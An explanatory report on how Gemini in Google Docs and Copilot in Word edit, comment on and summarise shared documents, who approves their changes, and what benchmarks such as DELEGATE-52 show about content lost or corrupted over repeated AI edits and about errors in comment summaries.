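# AI writing assistants in shared documents: unreviewed edits and how users keep control

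## What do AI assistants do in a shared document?

An AI writing assistant is a language model built into a document editor. It reads the document and, when asked, produces summaries, replies, comments or changes to the text. Google Docs has Gemini, and Microsoft Word has Copilot. Both editors let several people work on the same text, so a change that one person requests can alter sentences that someone else wrote and is still responsible for. The point at which someone has to approve such a change varies between the two products and between features of the same product.

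### How a shared editor works

A shared document sits on a company's server, and everyone who opens it works on the same copy. The software sends each person's typing to the server, merges it with everyone else's, and updates all the screens within moments. Two colleagues can therefore write in different paragraphs at the same time without having to reconcile two files later. Google Docs works this way by default, and Word does so for files in Microsoft's online storage.

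The owner of the document decides what each person may do in it. Someone with view rights can only read. Someone with comment rights can also comment and, in Google Docs, propose changes. Someone with edit rights can also change the text and accept or reject other people's proposals. A comment on a passage and its replies form a comment thread, which someone marks as resolved when the discussion is over.

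A direct edit changes the text immediately. A suggested edit appears in the document with new words in colour and deleted words struck through, but takes effect only when a person accepts it. Google Docs has a "Suggesting" mode for this. Word's nearest equivalent is tracked changes, which marks each insertion and deletion with its author's name until someone accepts or rejects it. Both programs also keep a version history, which lets people open, compare and restore earlier states of the document.

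A suggested edit that everyone ignores remains a proposal, while a direct edit stays in the text even if nobody notices it. The version history helps only after someone has noticed that there is a change to look for.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Anna has commented on the introduction of a report, and a colleague with edit rights wants to act on her comment. Google gives almost the same example in its help page on Gemini's comment features for early testers. The colleague opens the document, clicks "Ask Gemini" at the bottom of the screen and types a request to rewrite the introduction in line with Anna's comment. The colleague doesn't need to select the passage first because, according to Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs*, the assistant can use the request and the document to identify which part to change.

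The software then gathers material for the language model, including the typed request, the relevant text, Anna's comment and sometimes material from outside the document. The colleague can type "@" to choose particular files from a menu, and can also select where Gemini may search for others. Google (2026) listed the available sources in an announcement of 16 July as the user's Drive files, Gmail, the Chat messaging service and the web. A request of a dozen words may therefore produce an introduction that draws on an email Anna has never seen.

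Gemini's changes appear in the document as suggestions, and the colleague can accept them one at a time, accept them all or reject them all. Only the colleague can see the suggestions at this point. Google stated in the same July announcement that these edits "are only visible to you until you approve them". When the colleague accepts the new introduction, it enters the shared text, and Anna can see it for the first time.

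Google calls both a colleague's proposed edits and Gemini's "suggestions", but they are reviewed differently. When a colleague suggests an edit in Google Docs, the whole group can see it, and any editor can reply to it or reject it. Gemini's suggested edit is closer to a private preview. Only the person who asked for it has to judge it, and that person presumably wants the job done. The procedure doesn't require anyone to consult Anna before the change, although her comment prompted it.

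In Word, the process starts in much the same way. According to Microsoft's support page *Edit with Copilot in Word* (online in September 2026), the user chooses "Edit with Copilot" from the tools in the prompt box, types a request, and can add a source by typing a slash and the name of a document, email or meeting. Copilot then usually makes the change directly in the shared text. The user reviews the result afterwards and can undo it or go back to an earlier version. Microsoft therefore warns users on the same page to be careful with "sensitive or shared files".

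The one exception is when Copilot edits a shared document using Work IQ, the layer that connects it to an organisation's files, emails and meetings. It first shows a preview in the chat pane, and the user must confirm the changes.

### Google's release of 28 July 2026

Google launched Gemini's current way of editing on 10 March 2026, promising that its copy edits would stay private until the user approved them (9to5Google, 2026). The same launch brought "Match writing style", which looks for differences in tone between a document's contributors and suggests edits to even them out. At first, these features were available only in English, to business customers in the Gemini Alpha programme and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans, according to ITPro's *Google Workspace just got a huge Gemini update*. By July, Google was adding eleven languages to the eight it already supported.

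On 28 July, Google (2026) announced that Gemini could now read, summarise and act on the comments in a document. A user can ask for a summary of everything a particular colleague has written, or for a list of the unresolved issues holding up the project. The answer appears in the Gemini bar at the bottom of the screen or in the side panel, not in the document.

Gemini can also write comments. A user can ask for a single comment, such as a note asking a named colleague to check the statistics in one section, or for many. In Google's example of the second kind, Gemini reviews a blog post as a copy editor and leaves comments on clarity and narrative flow. The only instruction on Google's help page for adding "the suggested comments" is to click "Comment". A user could therefore add a whole round of comments after reading little of it, and the other authors would still have to deal with each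 one.

Drafted replies work in a similar way. The user might ask Gemini to confirm in a thread that a launch date is approved, or to answer a colleague's question with a link to a file. Gemini writes the reply, and the user clicks "Reply" to post it. Gemini can also propose changes to the text in response to reviewers' comments, as it did with Anna's introduction.

AI assistants sometimes act without being asked. Google wrote that users may see unprompted offers to summarise the comments when they open a document, and that Gemini may generate a reply automatically when a user clicks into an existing thread. The user still decides whether to post the reply, but may see a finished version before working out what to say or whether the thread needs an answer.

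Android Authority's *Gemini can now read, respond to, and make changes based on comments* (2026) confirmed the day after the release that Gemini does not post comments or change the document on its own. Its reporters briefly tried the summaries and the new comments and thought they worked "quite well", but they did not count errors.

Only people with edit access on certain paid plans can use the comment features. A reviewer who can comment but not edit may therefore receive replies drafted by Gemini without being able to use it to respond. The restriction also means that nobody can use Gemini to change text they couldn't already edit themselves.

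Google's "Help me create", which drafts a whole document from a prompt, has worked differently. According to Google's help page in April 2025, the draft streams straight into the document as Gemini generates it, and collaborators with edit access can watch. If something interrupts the process, such as a safety check, a partial draft may remain in the version history. The history also lists the account owner, not Gemini, as the author of whatever Gemini added. Google relaunched the tool in March 2026, so these details may have changed.

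### Copilot in Word and the move to direct edits

Microsoft has moved towards letting its assistant change the text before the user reviews the changes. Microsoft (2025) gave November 2025 as the general release date for Agent Mode in Word, which the company later renamed Edit with Copilot. In this mode, a user asks for edits in a chat pane and then reviews a summary of what changed.

On 25 February 2026, Microsoft added a further step to its public roadmap, under which Copilot's ordinary chat in Word would be able to edit the document by default (Microsoft, 2026). Users would be able to review and reverse the changes, or turn the feature off. Until then, users had to choose the editing mode. Under the plan, a user who only wanted to talk about the document would have to know that editing could be turned off.

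It is unclear whether that default has reached everyone. Microsoft planned it for March 2026, but the roadmap still listed it as "in development" in June. Microsoft's *Copilot entry point changes in Word and handoff to Agent in chat* (2026) informed administrators of a related change that would make an editing agent in the chat pane the main way to use Copilot in Word, and Microsoft (2026) later moved the worldwide rollout to April through June. Yet on its support page of September 2026, Microsoft still told people to switch on Edit with Copilot themselves. Before typing a question into Copilot beside a shared document, users may want to check whether the editing mode is already on.

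The next set of features was for people who need a record of changes, such as lawyers, finance staff and compliance officers. In *Copilot in Word*, Hendrich (2026) announced for Microsoft on 8 April that Copilot could turn on tracked changes and mark its edits word by word. It could also attach comments to the right passage, read and reply to them, and manage the threads. In one sample prompt, the user asks Copilot to tighten an executive summary with tracked changes on, without rewriting whole sentences unless necessary.

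Another sample prompt asks Copilot to summarize all unresolved tracked changes and comments in a short "Review Summary" at the top of the document. This summary becomes part of the shared text, and colleagues who have not read the threads may assume it accurately reflects the discussion. In Google Docs, the equivalent summary stays in the Gemini panel of the person who asked for it.

Since August 2025, Word's Copilot summary has included an Activity tab, on by default, that shows recent comments and edits so users can catch up, according to Microsoft's *View recent activity in Word with Dynamic Document Snapshot* (2025).

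### Can Copilot handle comments and tracked changes?

Microsoft has published two incompatible answers. In April, Hendrich's announcement gave an unqualified yes. On the support page online in September, Microsoft wrote that Edit with Copilot cannot add or modify comments "at this time", and warned that rewriting a commented paragraph may delete the comment. It also wrote that Copilot cannot turn tracked changes on or off, or accept or reject them. If tracking is already on, Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes.

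The support page is probably the more out of date of the two, although it looks newer. It describes Edit with Copilot as still rolling out to many customers and directs some of them to preview programmes to get it. The April announcement covered only a preview in Word on Windows, for people in Microsoft's Frontier programme (its early-access scheme for AI features) who used the Beta Channel of Office. Both accounts could therefore have been true for a few months, each for a different group of users.

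A notice to administrators resolves most of the conflict. On 8 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) scheduled the April features for general release worldwide to Copilot users on Windows and Mac, starting in early June and finishing by early July. The listed features include turning on tracked changes and creating, reading and answering comments. The April account is therefore the better guide now for those two platforms, and the limits on the support page are most likely left over from an earlier stage.

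The June notice does not cover Word on the web, for which Hendrich had promised support "soon", so the old restrictions may still apply to people who edit in a browser. Microsoft also did not list accepting or rejecting tracked changes among the new abilities in April or June. On the published evidence, Copilot can propose a tracked change, but a person still has to accept or reject it.

People in the same organisation may not have the same Copilot features. Microsoft explains in its release notes, which ran to early November 2026, that it gives new features first to some of an organisation's users and later to the rest. In June, Seton Hall University told staff and students in *What's New in Microsoft 365* (2026) that Copilot inside Word was now available only to people with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Two people writing the same report may therefore have different ideas of what an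 assistant can do to it, and one of them may have no assistant.

For contracts, Microsoft chose the more cautious design from the start. Its Legal Agent for Word, introduced at the end of April, compares clauses with a firm's own rules and proposes edits as tracked changes (Microsoft, 2026). The agent was still in preview when Microsoft updated its notice on 7 October (Microsoft, 2026).

Copilot Pages, a web editor where colleagues and Copilot write on a shared page, also uses suggestions. Microsoft (2026) describes a "Suggest edits" option that users can select to get feedback on the writing, and scheduled its general release for the end of August. Copilot thus edits ordinary Word documents directly but proposes its changes in Pages and in legal work.

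### Changes since September 2026

Google's changes this autumn have mostly concerned how people talk to Gemini. Hale (2026), in *You can now talk to Gemini directly in your Google Docs*, reported on 4 September that users could now speak with the assistant in Docs, Drive and Gmail. On 29 October, Google added previews and editing to the separate Gemini app. According to Schenck (2026), in *Google brings richer document editing to Gemini on mobile and the web*, users can request revisions directly on the preview of a file that Gemini has made, with PDFs supported on the phone and more file types on the web. These revisions are to one person's draft. The clearest statement of who approves which edits in a shared Google document still dates from July.

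Microsoft has changed more, and not all of its changes add AI. In September it began turning off text predictions, the grey words that appear ahead of the cursor in Word, by default. Users can turn them back on, according to Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* (2026). Microsoft also added source citations to Copilot's answers in Word. Endicott (2026), in *Copilot in Word finally shows where its answers come from*, welcomed them as a way to check an answer instead of trusting it. The feature was slow to arrive, and Office Watch had not yet seen it on its own test machines on 6 October, according to its article *Copilot in Word Now Cites Its Sources, Here's How to Use It* (2026).

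The October changes may matter more for shared documents. Microsoft (2026) described automations that start a task on a schedule or when an event occurs, with a worldwide release planned for November. They run in Copilot Cowork, the part of Copilot where people delegate multi-step work. An assistant that does this kind of work is usually called an agent, and these automations let it start when nobody is at the keyboard.

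Microsoft also announced Autopilot, an always-on agent with its own account, mailbox and files, available to Frontier customers from November. The company promises "approval guardrails" that keep consequential actions under human control, but it does not say whether rewriting a paragraph in a colleague's document counts as consequential.

In November, Microsoft (2026) added full Word editing to the Copilot app, and changes made there carry over to the ordinary version of Word. Its shared Workspaces, where a team and Copilot work on a continuing project, also began showing Frontier users recent changes and unresolved items, with a worldwide release due in December.

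### Who sees an edit, and what record remains

Once a change is in the text, co-authors depend on the record kept by the editing software. Google's only stated rule on attribution covers drafts from "Help me create", which the version history credits to the account owner. Accepted suggestions probably appear under the requester's name as well, though Google does not state this in its editing instructions. On its support page for Word, Microsoft mentions undo and earlier versions but does not say whose name goes on Copilot's changes.

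According to Microsoft documentation updated on 1 December 2026, Office stores a hidden marker in files created or edited with AI-enabled tools. The marker remains even after several people edit the file. Text generated by the AI model also carries a separate, imperceptible watermark that the model provider's own software can detect.

Neither shows which sentences came from Copilot or who accepted them, which a co-author is likely to want to know. The hidden marker applies to the whole file, and Microsoft warns that this information "isn't a record of who wrote each part". Rewriting the text or converting the file to another format can remove or alter the marker.

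The table sets out the position for each main feature, with the date of the documentation behind it.

| Feature | Who sees the output before approval | Who can approve it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: summary of comments (July 2026) | The requester | No approval needed; it stays outside the document | Gemini's conversation history |
| Gemini: drafted comment or reply (July 2026) | The requester | The requester, who needs edit rights | The posted comment or reply |
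| Gemini: suggested edit (July 2026) | Only the requester | The requester, who needs edit rights | Version history |
| Gemini: "Help me create" draft (April 2025) | Everyone with edit rights, as it streams in | Nobody; the text enters as Gemini generates it | Version history, under the account owner's name |
| Copilot in Word: direct edit, tracking off (September 2026) | Nobody | Nobody; people can undo it afterwards | Earlier versions; hidden AI marker in the file |
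| Copilot in Word: edit with tracking on (June 2026) | Anyone who opens the document with markup showing | Any person with edit rights | Tracked changes until someone rules on them, then earlier versions; hidden AI marker |
| Copilot in Word: edit that uses Work IQ in a shared document (September 2026) | The requester, in the chat pane | The requester | Earlier versions; hidden AI marker |
| Copilot in Word: new comment or reply (June 2026) | Microsoft describes no preview | Microsoft describes no approval step | The comment in its thread |

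## How often do an assistant's edits damage a document?

Copilot often changes a Word document before anyone has reviewed the change, and Gemini's suggestions in Google Docs need only one person's approval. The risk depends partly on how often their edits are wrong. Neither product seems to have a public error rate, so the best evidence comes from simulations. In the most relevant one, three Microsoft researchers had language models edit documents 20 times in a row with nobody checking the results. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reported that even the three best models lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

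The test was much harsher than ordinary editing, so that figure is not an estimate of how much Copilot or Gemini would damage a report. How the damage happened is more informative than the total.

### How DELEGATE-52 works

The researchers' benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains five to ten editing tasks and a real document from the internet, 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the tasks don't require, such as an expense policy alongside a set of accounts.

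To grade an edit, researchers normally need a correct version to compare it with, but writing one for each of the benchmark's 2,125 tasks would have been expensive. Laban and colleagues instead paired every instruction with its reverse. In one environment, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any meaningful difference counts as damage.

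The researchers call each pair of edits a round trip. They ran ten round trips (20 edits) in a row, starting each one from the version the previous one had produced. The reconstruction score after 20 edits is the similarity between the original document and the final version. A score of 100% means that all the content survived.

To measure similarity, the researchers wrote a separate program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. The score falls if a model changes 200 g of butter to 800 g, but not if it writes 0.2 kg. General-purpose measures were much worse at telling these cases apart. When GPT 5.4 judged similarity, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the programs' scores on the harder cases.

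A model could earn a perfect score by ignoring the instruction and returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. They found that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but only part of it in about one step in six. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

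### How much survived 20 edits?

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, which lost half of the content on average. The table shows eight of them. A "large failure" is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
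| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The researchers considered a model ready for a field if it kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field where most models (17 of the 19) met it.

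Early scores were a poor guide to final scores. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but GPT 5 finished nearly 16 points behind. So a team that likes how an assistant edits one paragraph has learned little about what it will do to a document over a month.

The scores also fell more slowly as the test went on. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first round trip. If it had kept the same share of the remaining content each time, its score after ten round trips would have been about 56% (0.943 to the tenth power), but it was 71.5%. It lost about 4.5% of the remaining content per round trip in the first half of the test and about 2.1% in the second half.

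Repetition is part of the explanation, because most environments had fewer than ten tasks and the later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1% when it repeated one task ten times, and at 66.9% when the tasks rotated. Laban and colleagues therefore suspect that ten different tasks would have done more damage than they measured. By the same logic, a document that gets the same routine update every week may be safer than one that people keep reorganising in new ways.

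The rest may be an effect of averaging. Suppose that half of all documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% in every round trip. The average score is 94.3% after one round trip and about 65% after ten. That is well above the 56% that would remain if every document lost 5.7% each time, because half the documents never degrade. The documents in DELEGATE-52 also varied greatly in how much damage they took. A slower average decline doesn't mean that a fragile document gets safer with each edit.

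When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7%, and none of the four models they tried levelled off.

### A few bad edits do most of the damage

In individual runs, the models reproduced the document almost perfectly in some round trips, then typically lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. The average scores make the damage look gradual, with a loss of a few per cent per edit.

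Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total loss to these large failures, though their own results range from 81% for GPT 5.4 to 97% for the weakest model. Better models had fewer large failures, and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

In GPT 5.4's first round trip, for example, 13.9% of runs had a large failure, and most of the other documents had little damage. A person who checks the first few edits will therefore probably find nothing seriously wrong, and may be checking less carefully when a bad edit occurs.

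The researchers also separated deletion from corruption. They counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries or recipe steps, before and after a round trip. They treated any drop in the number of elements as deletion and the rest of the damage as corruption, meaning content that was still there but wrong. Deletion explained 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet.

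This doesn't mean that stronger models corrupt more text in total. GPT 4o lost about 85 points over the test, of which roughly 25 were corruption by this measure. Claude 4.6 Opus lost about 27 points, of which roughly 20 were corruption. The stronger model mainly stopped dropping things. (These are rough comparisons, because the deletion analysis covered only 38 of the 52 fields.)

The remaining errors are harder to find than a missing section, which makes a document visibly shorter. A wrong date, for example, looks much like the right one. The counting method can also miss deletions, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the total unchanged. In a second analysis, the researchers labelled individual failures by type, and deletion accounted for 28–43% of them, depending on the model.

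### Longer documents, extra files and tools

Longer documents lost a much larger share of their content. The researchers tested GPT 5.4 on shorter and longer versions of the same files, using documents such as calendars and playlists that could be shortened without spoiling them. After 20 edits, the model had kept 91.4% of the content in the 1,000-token versions and 59.9% in the 10,000-token versions. Each additional 1,000 tokens reduced the share kept by about 0.7 percentage points after the first round trip and 3.6 after the tenth. Ten thousand tokens is roughly 7,500 English words, and many shared reports are longer.

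Irrelevant files caused a smaller loss, which also grew with more edits. After two edits, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% with these files and 94.7% without them. After 20 edits, it scored 71.5% with them and 77.8% without them. Gemini and Copilot can both draw on emails and other files while editing, so choosing one or two sources by hand may be safer than letting the assistant search everything, although nobody has tested this in either product.

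In the main test, the models had to write out the complete edited document. When Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and run Python code, the models' final scores fell by an average of six points. GPT 5.4, the best of the four, dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%.

This probably reflects those particular tools more than tools in general. None of them was designed to replace a single sentence. A model could do that by writing a short program, but if it used the file-writing tool, it had to reproduce the whole file, which tends to introduce errors. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 used code alone for around 40% of their edits and lost about three points, while GPT 5.1 and GPT 4.1 used it for 15% or less and lost eight or nine. The pattern fits this explanation, but four models are too few to prove the connection.

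An assistant that changes only the selected words might therefore do much less damage. The benefit would be smaller for tasks like splitting a ledger, where most of the document has to move.

### Does the 25% figure apply to Word and Google Docs?

The results of DELEGATE-52 probably don't apply to everyday requests. Someone who asks Copilot to shorten a paragraph usually looks at the result and can undo it if it is bad. In DELEGATE-52, each edit started from the damage left by the last, and nobody stepped in to correct it. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether a person given the same instructions would have done better.

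Every edit in the tasks also had to be reversible, which ruled out ordinary requests such as "make this clearer", where many answers are acceptable. Laban and colleagues found that reorganising a whole document was somewhat harder for models than making local changes to words. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 94.0% on tasks with one type of operation and 82.6% on tasks that combined five.

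Other differences suggest that edits may do more damage in everyday use than in the tests. Many of the test files were structured data, which the models handled better than natural prose. After one round trip, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% in the science and engineering fields and 89.9% in the everyday ones. Most shared documents in Word and Google Docs are closer to the everyday group. Users also give vaguer instructions than the researchers did and revise those instructions as they go, which the researchers expect would increase the damage.

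*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which Microsoft Research published on 15 May 2026 in response to the attention its researchers' paper had received, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says the simple tools they used should not be treated as representative of commercial products. It puts the loss for strong models at 19–34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% for Python. It adds that commercial systems can reduce such losses with checking steps and specialised software.

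Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, but its points about the test's design are fair. Its claim about commercial systems is harder to assess because the follow-up contains no results for Copilot or any other product. Running DELEGATE-52 through Word's own editing features would settle much of the argument.

### What do tests of newer models show?

The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several others. No one seems to have published DELEGATE-52 results for them. They would probably score higher, since OpenAI's results rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4 in 16 months. Other tests suggest that the problem hasn't gone away.

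*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) evaluates three AI products, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Sol, WorkBuddy and Doubao, on 170 tasks with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. A product passed a task only if it made every required change and left all protected content alone. In the results, fixed on 26 September, Codex passed 42 of the 50 easy tasks, 44 of the 70 medium ones and none of the 50 hard ones. WorkBuddy and Doubao also failed every hard task.

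Some of these failures were minor. Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them, each time because a hidden worksheet had become visible. In the medium tasks, it made all the required changes in 49 cases but failed five of those because something else had changed. That rate of about one in ten is perhaps the closest available estimate of how often a current model damages office files when editing them. But it comes from a single benchmark, whose medium tasks mostly had Chinese instructions, and the products did not all get the same number of attempts.

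On the hard tasks, which each involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, Codex returned 49 usable sets of files. In all 49, the automatic check found changes to document text that should have stayed the same. Wu and Wu did not have people judge how serious the changes were, and they warn that their checks may reject harmless alternatives.

In one test, WorkBuddy had to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance. According to the person who ran the test, it entered the new deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice must comply with the rules. In a shared contract, a colleague may have negotiated that condition.

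Models also rewrite more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports this for computer code edited by models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A more explicit prompt cut GPT-5.5's unnecessary changes by almost half, and Claude Opus 4.7's by about a fifth, without making their solutions less accurate. Telling an assistant exactly what to leave alone takes little effort and may also help with prose, which the experiment didn't cover.

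An assistant can also change too little. If a team corrects the number of participants in a study, the percentages, the abstract and a sentence in the conclusion may all need to change. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether AI systems make these further changes in 89 scientific manuscripts. The best system missed about 30% of the harder cases, such as statements that paraphrased the original fact. Asking the same model to plan its edits first lowered its score from 70.5% to 55.5%.

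*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) found the same weakness in structured documents such as invoices and travel plans. Six small or medium-sized models got between 68.3% and 93.0% of revisions completely right, and most of their errors were missed updates. The models did better when they could see the conversation in which the user had built the document, because it explained how the parts depended on each other. In a team, some of that explanation may exist only in a meeting or in someone's memory.

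A reconstruction score can't detect this kind of damage. Every sentence the assistant left alone survives intact, and some of them are now false.

### How an editor can erase a colleague's typing

An assistant can also destroy text when the model has made no mistake. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to change the title of a paper. The agent reads the file, and while it works, a co-author revises a section. The agent then saves its own copy of the whole file, with the new title and the old section, which overwrites the co-author's revision. The title is correct and the file opens normally, so there is no obvious sign that anything went wrong.

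This has happened in Sim, a product in which people and AI agents edit files together. In an undated engineering post, its developers wrote that their first attempt replaced the entire document with the agent's version each time the agent produced some text. This worked when one person was editing alone, but when a second person was typing, their latest words vanished.

Shared editors normally avoid such losses by merging each person's changes instead of replacing the whole document. Sim's developers made their agent work in the same way:

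1. The software makes a private copy of the document when the agent starts.
2. It compares each new piece of the agent's text with that copy, so that only the agent's own changes show up as differences.
3. It sends those differences to the shared document, where they merge with everyone else's typing.

The software needs the private copy because, if it compared the agent's text with the live document, it would treat a colleague's new sentence as a difference to remove.

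The developers then tested what happens when an agent deletes a paragraph that someone is still editing. The software kept the person's words and attached them to the nearest surviving text, although the developers had expected them to disappear. Someone still has to read the result, because a sentence that made sense in the deleted paragraph may not make sense in its new position.

Merging also doesn't check whether an edit should have been made. Chen and colleagues planted errors, such as unwanted changes to protected text, in edits to scientific documents and compared several ways of saving the result. Git, a widely used program for merging versions of files, merged 176 of 180 edits without a conflict and handled every case of simultaneous editing, but it let through 123 planted errors.

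Before an agent edits anything, the researchers' own system draws up what they call a contract, which records the version of the document the agent has read, the files it may change, the number of lines it may alter and the passages that must be kept. The system blocks the edit if it breaks any of these terms or if the document has changed in the meantime. No planted errors got through, and the agents completed 84–89% of the tasks, depending on how the system drew up the contract.

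These results show which safeguards work, but not how often accidents happen, because the researchers caused the errors on purpose. The test also used small, older models and files in LaTeX, a format for scientific papers. Neither this study nor Sim's account is evidence that Gemini or Copilot overwrites people's typing.

A related problem could still arise in Google Docs. While Gemini's rewrite of a paragraph awaits approval, a colleague who can't see the rewrite may improve the same paragraph. The person who requested the rewrite should reread the current text before accepting Gemini's version.

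### How an edit can delete a comment

Microsoft warns that Edit with Copilot may delete a comment when it changes the paragraph the comment is attached to. The likely reason is that a comment in Word belongs to a particular piece of text, and if the software replaces that text, the comment may have nothing left to attach to. The warning covers the whole paragraph, so a change to the first sentence could delete a comment on the last.

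Microsoft doesn't say how often this happens. The warning may be out of date, like other limits on the same support page. Copilot can now write comments, but that doesn't guarantee it will keep existing ones when it rewrites text.

Losing a comment could matter more than a clumsy sentence. Suppose a finance manager has commented "we can't promise this date" on a paragraph, and a colleague asks Copilot to shorten it. If the comment disappears, the next reader will see the promise without the objection. Until Microsoft clarifies whether comments survive a rewrite, it is safest to deal with them or copy them elsewhere before asking Copilot to rewrite the paragraph.

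## What can go wrong in comment summaries and drafted replies?

A bad summary of the comments gives one person a wrong idea of what the others think. A colleague may eventually notice a bad edit because it stays in the text, but a summary doesn't change the document, and in Google Docs nobody else sees it. Once someone posts a drafted reply, colleagues will treat it as that person's word and may act on it, even if it's wrong.

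### Four ways to lose an objection

Suppose a launch plan contains the sentence "The new billing system goes live on 1 April", and four people comment on it. Priya, in marketing, is happy with the date. Lena, in legal, writes that the company can't go live until the payment provider signs a data agreement. Marcus, an engineer, replies that he thinks the provider will sign this week. Tom, in support, agrees with the date but wants a week to train his staff.

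Daniel owns the plan. The document has sixty other comments, so he asks the assistant for a summary. From an accurate summary, he would learn that Lena is blocking the launch until the provider signs, that Marcus expects a signature but nobody has confirmed it, and that the other two support the date. The table shows four ways the summary could go wrong.

| Error | What Daniel reads | What it could cost |
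|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Reviewers support 1 April. Customer support wants a week for training." | Daniel launches without the agreement, while Lena assumes he has read her comment |
| Softening | "Legal suggests following up on the data agreement." | Daniel adds the agreement to a list of things to finish after the launch |
| Wrong person | "Tom wants the provider to sign a data agreement first." | Daniel asks Tom, who has no view on it and tells him to go ahead |
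| False resolution | "Legal's concern is resolved, as the provider is signing this week." | Daniel closes the thread and nobody chases the provider |

The false resolution is probably the worst of these errors, because it gives Daniel a reason not to open the thread. The wrong name at least leads him to ask a colleague, who may remember that Lena made the point.

Two of the sample prompts in Google's July announcement raise this problem. One asks for a list of unresolved issues, which requires the assistant to distinguish an expectation, such as Marcus's, from an agreement. The other asks for a summary of one person's comments, which can mislead because a summary of only Marcus's comments would include the good news about the provider but not the objection he was answering.

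### How common are these errors?

Researchers have studied meeting assistants more closely than comment summaries. Meetings are a reasonable comparison because they also involve several people who disagree and leave things unsettled. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models at Microsoft on transcripts of 20 meetings. Software wrote questions that a participant might plausibly ask, focusing on the kinds that had already produced bad answers. An AI evaluator scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or below on either counted as a failure.

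GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. These rates are higher than a normal user would see, because the software searched for questions that would cause failures. In a separate comparison on five of the transcripts, the targeted search produced failures 7.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a version that chose question types at random.

The failures look a lot like Daniel's bad summaries. In 16.0% of them, the model credited a statement to the wrong speaker. In 13.4%, it presented a tentative discussion as a decision. The largest group (27.3%) was confident paraphrases of vague remarks. Another 10.4% were tasks, owners or deadlines that the model had made up or stated more precisely than anyone in the meeting had.

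GPT-5.2-chat invented fewer tasks than the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. The counts work out at about 28 and 52, from a similar number of questions. Invented tasks still made up a larger share of GPT-5.2-chat's failures (15.8% against 9.9%) because it failed much less often overall. Wrong attributions fell even more steeply, from about 102 with GPT-4.1-mini to 19 with GPT-5.2-chat.

Summaries of short conversations also contain errors, although a thread of four comments is much easier to summarise than these transcripts, which ran to hundreds of turns. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), people checked summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. In 29.7% of the summaries, at least one turn was missing altogether, most often from the middle of the conversation. In 20.8%, the summary presented a speaker's statement as fact, the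 kind of error that turns "I think they'll sign this week" into "they're signing this week".

The standard for omissions was strict, since a summary had to include every turn except a greeting in some form. The summaries also came from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, and current models would probably do better.

### Summaries tend to blur disagreement

Lena is one of four reviewers, and summaries tend to favour the majority. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues warn that summaries of conflicting opinions can "project a consensus that does not exist". They tested several models on film reviews. Critics held opposing views on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. Some strong models, including GPT-5, summarised the disagreement reasonably well when they had to combine the reviews themselves, but smaller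 or differently trained models did much worse.

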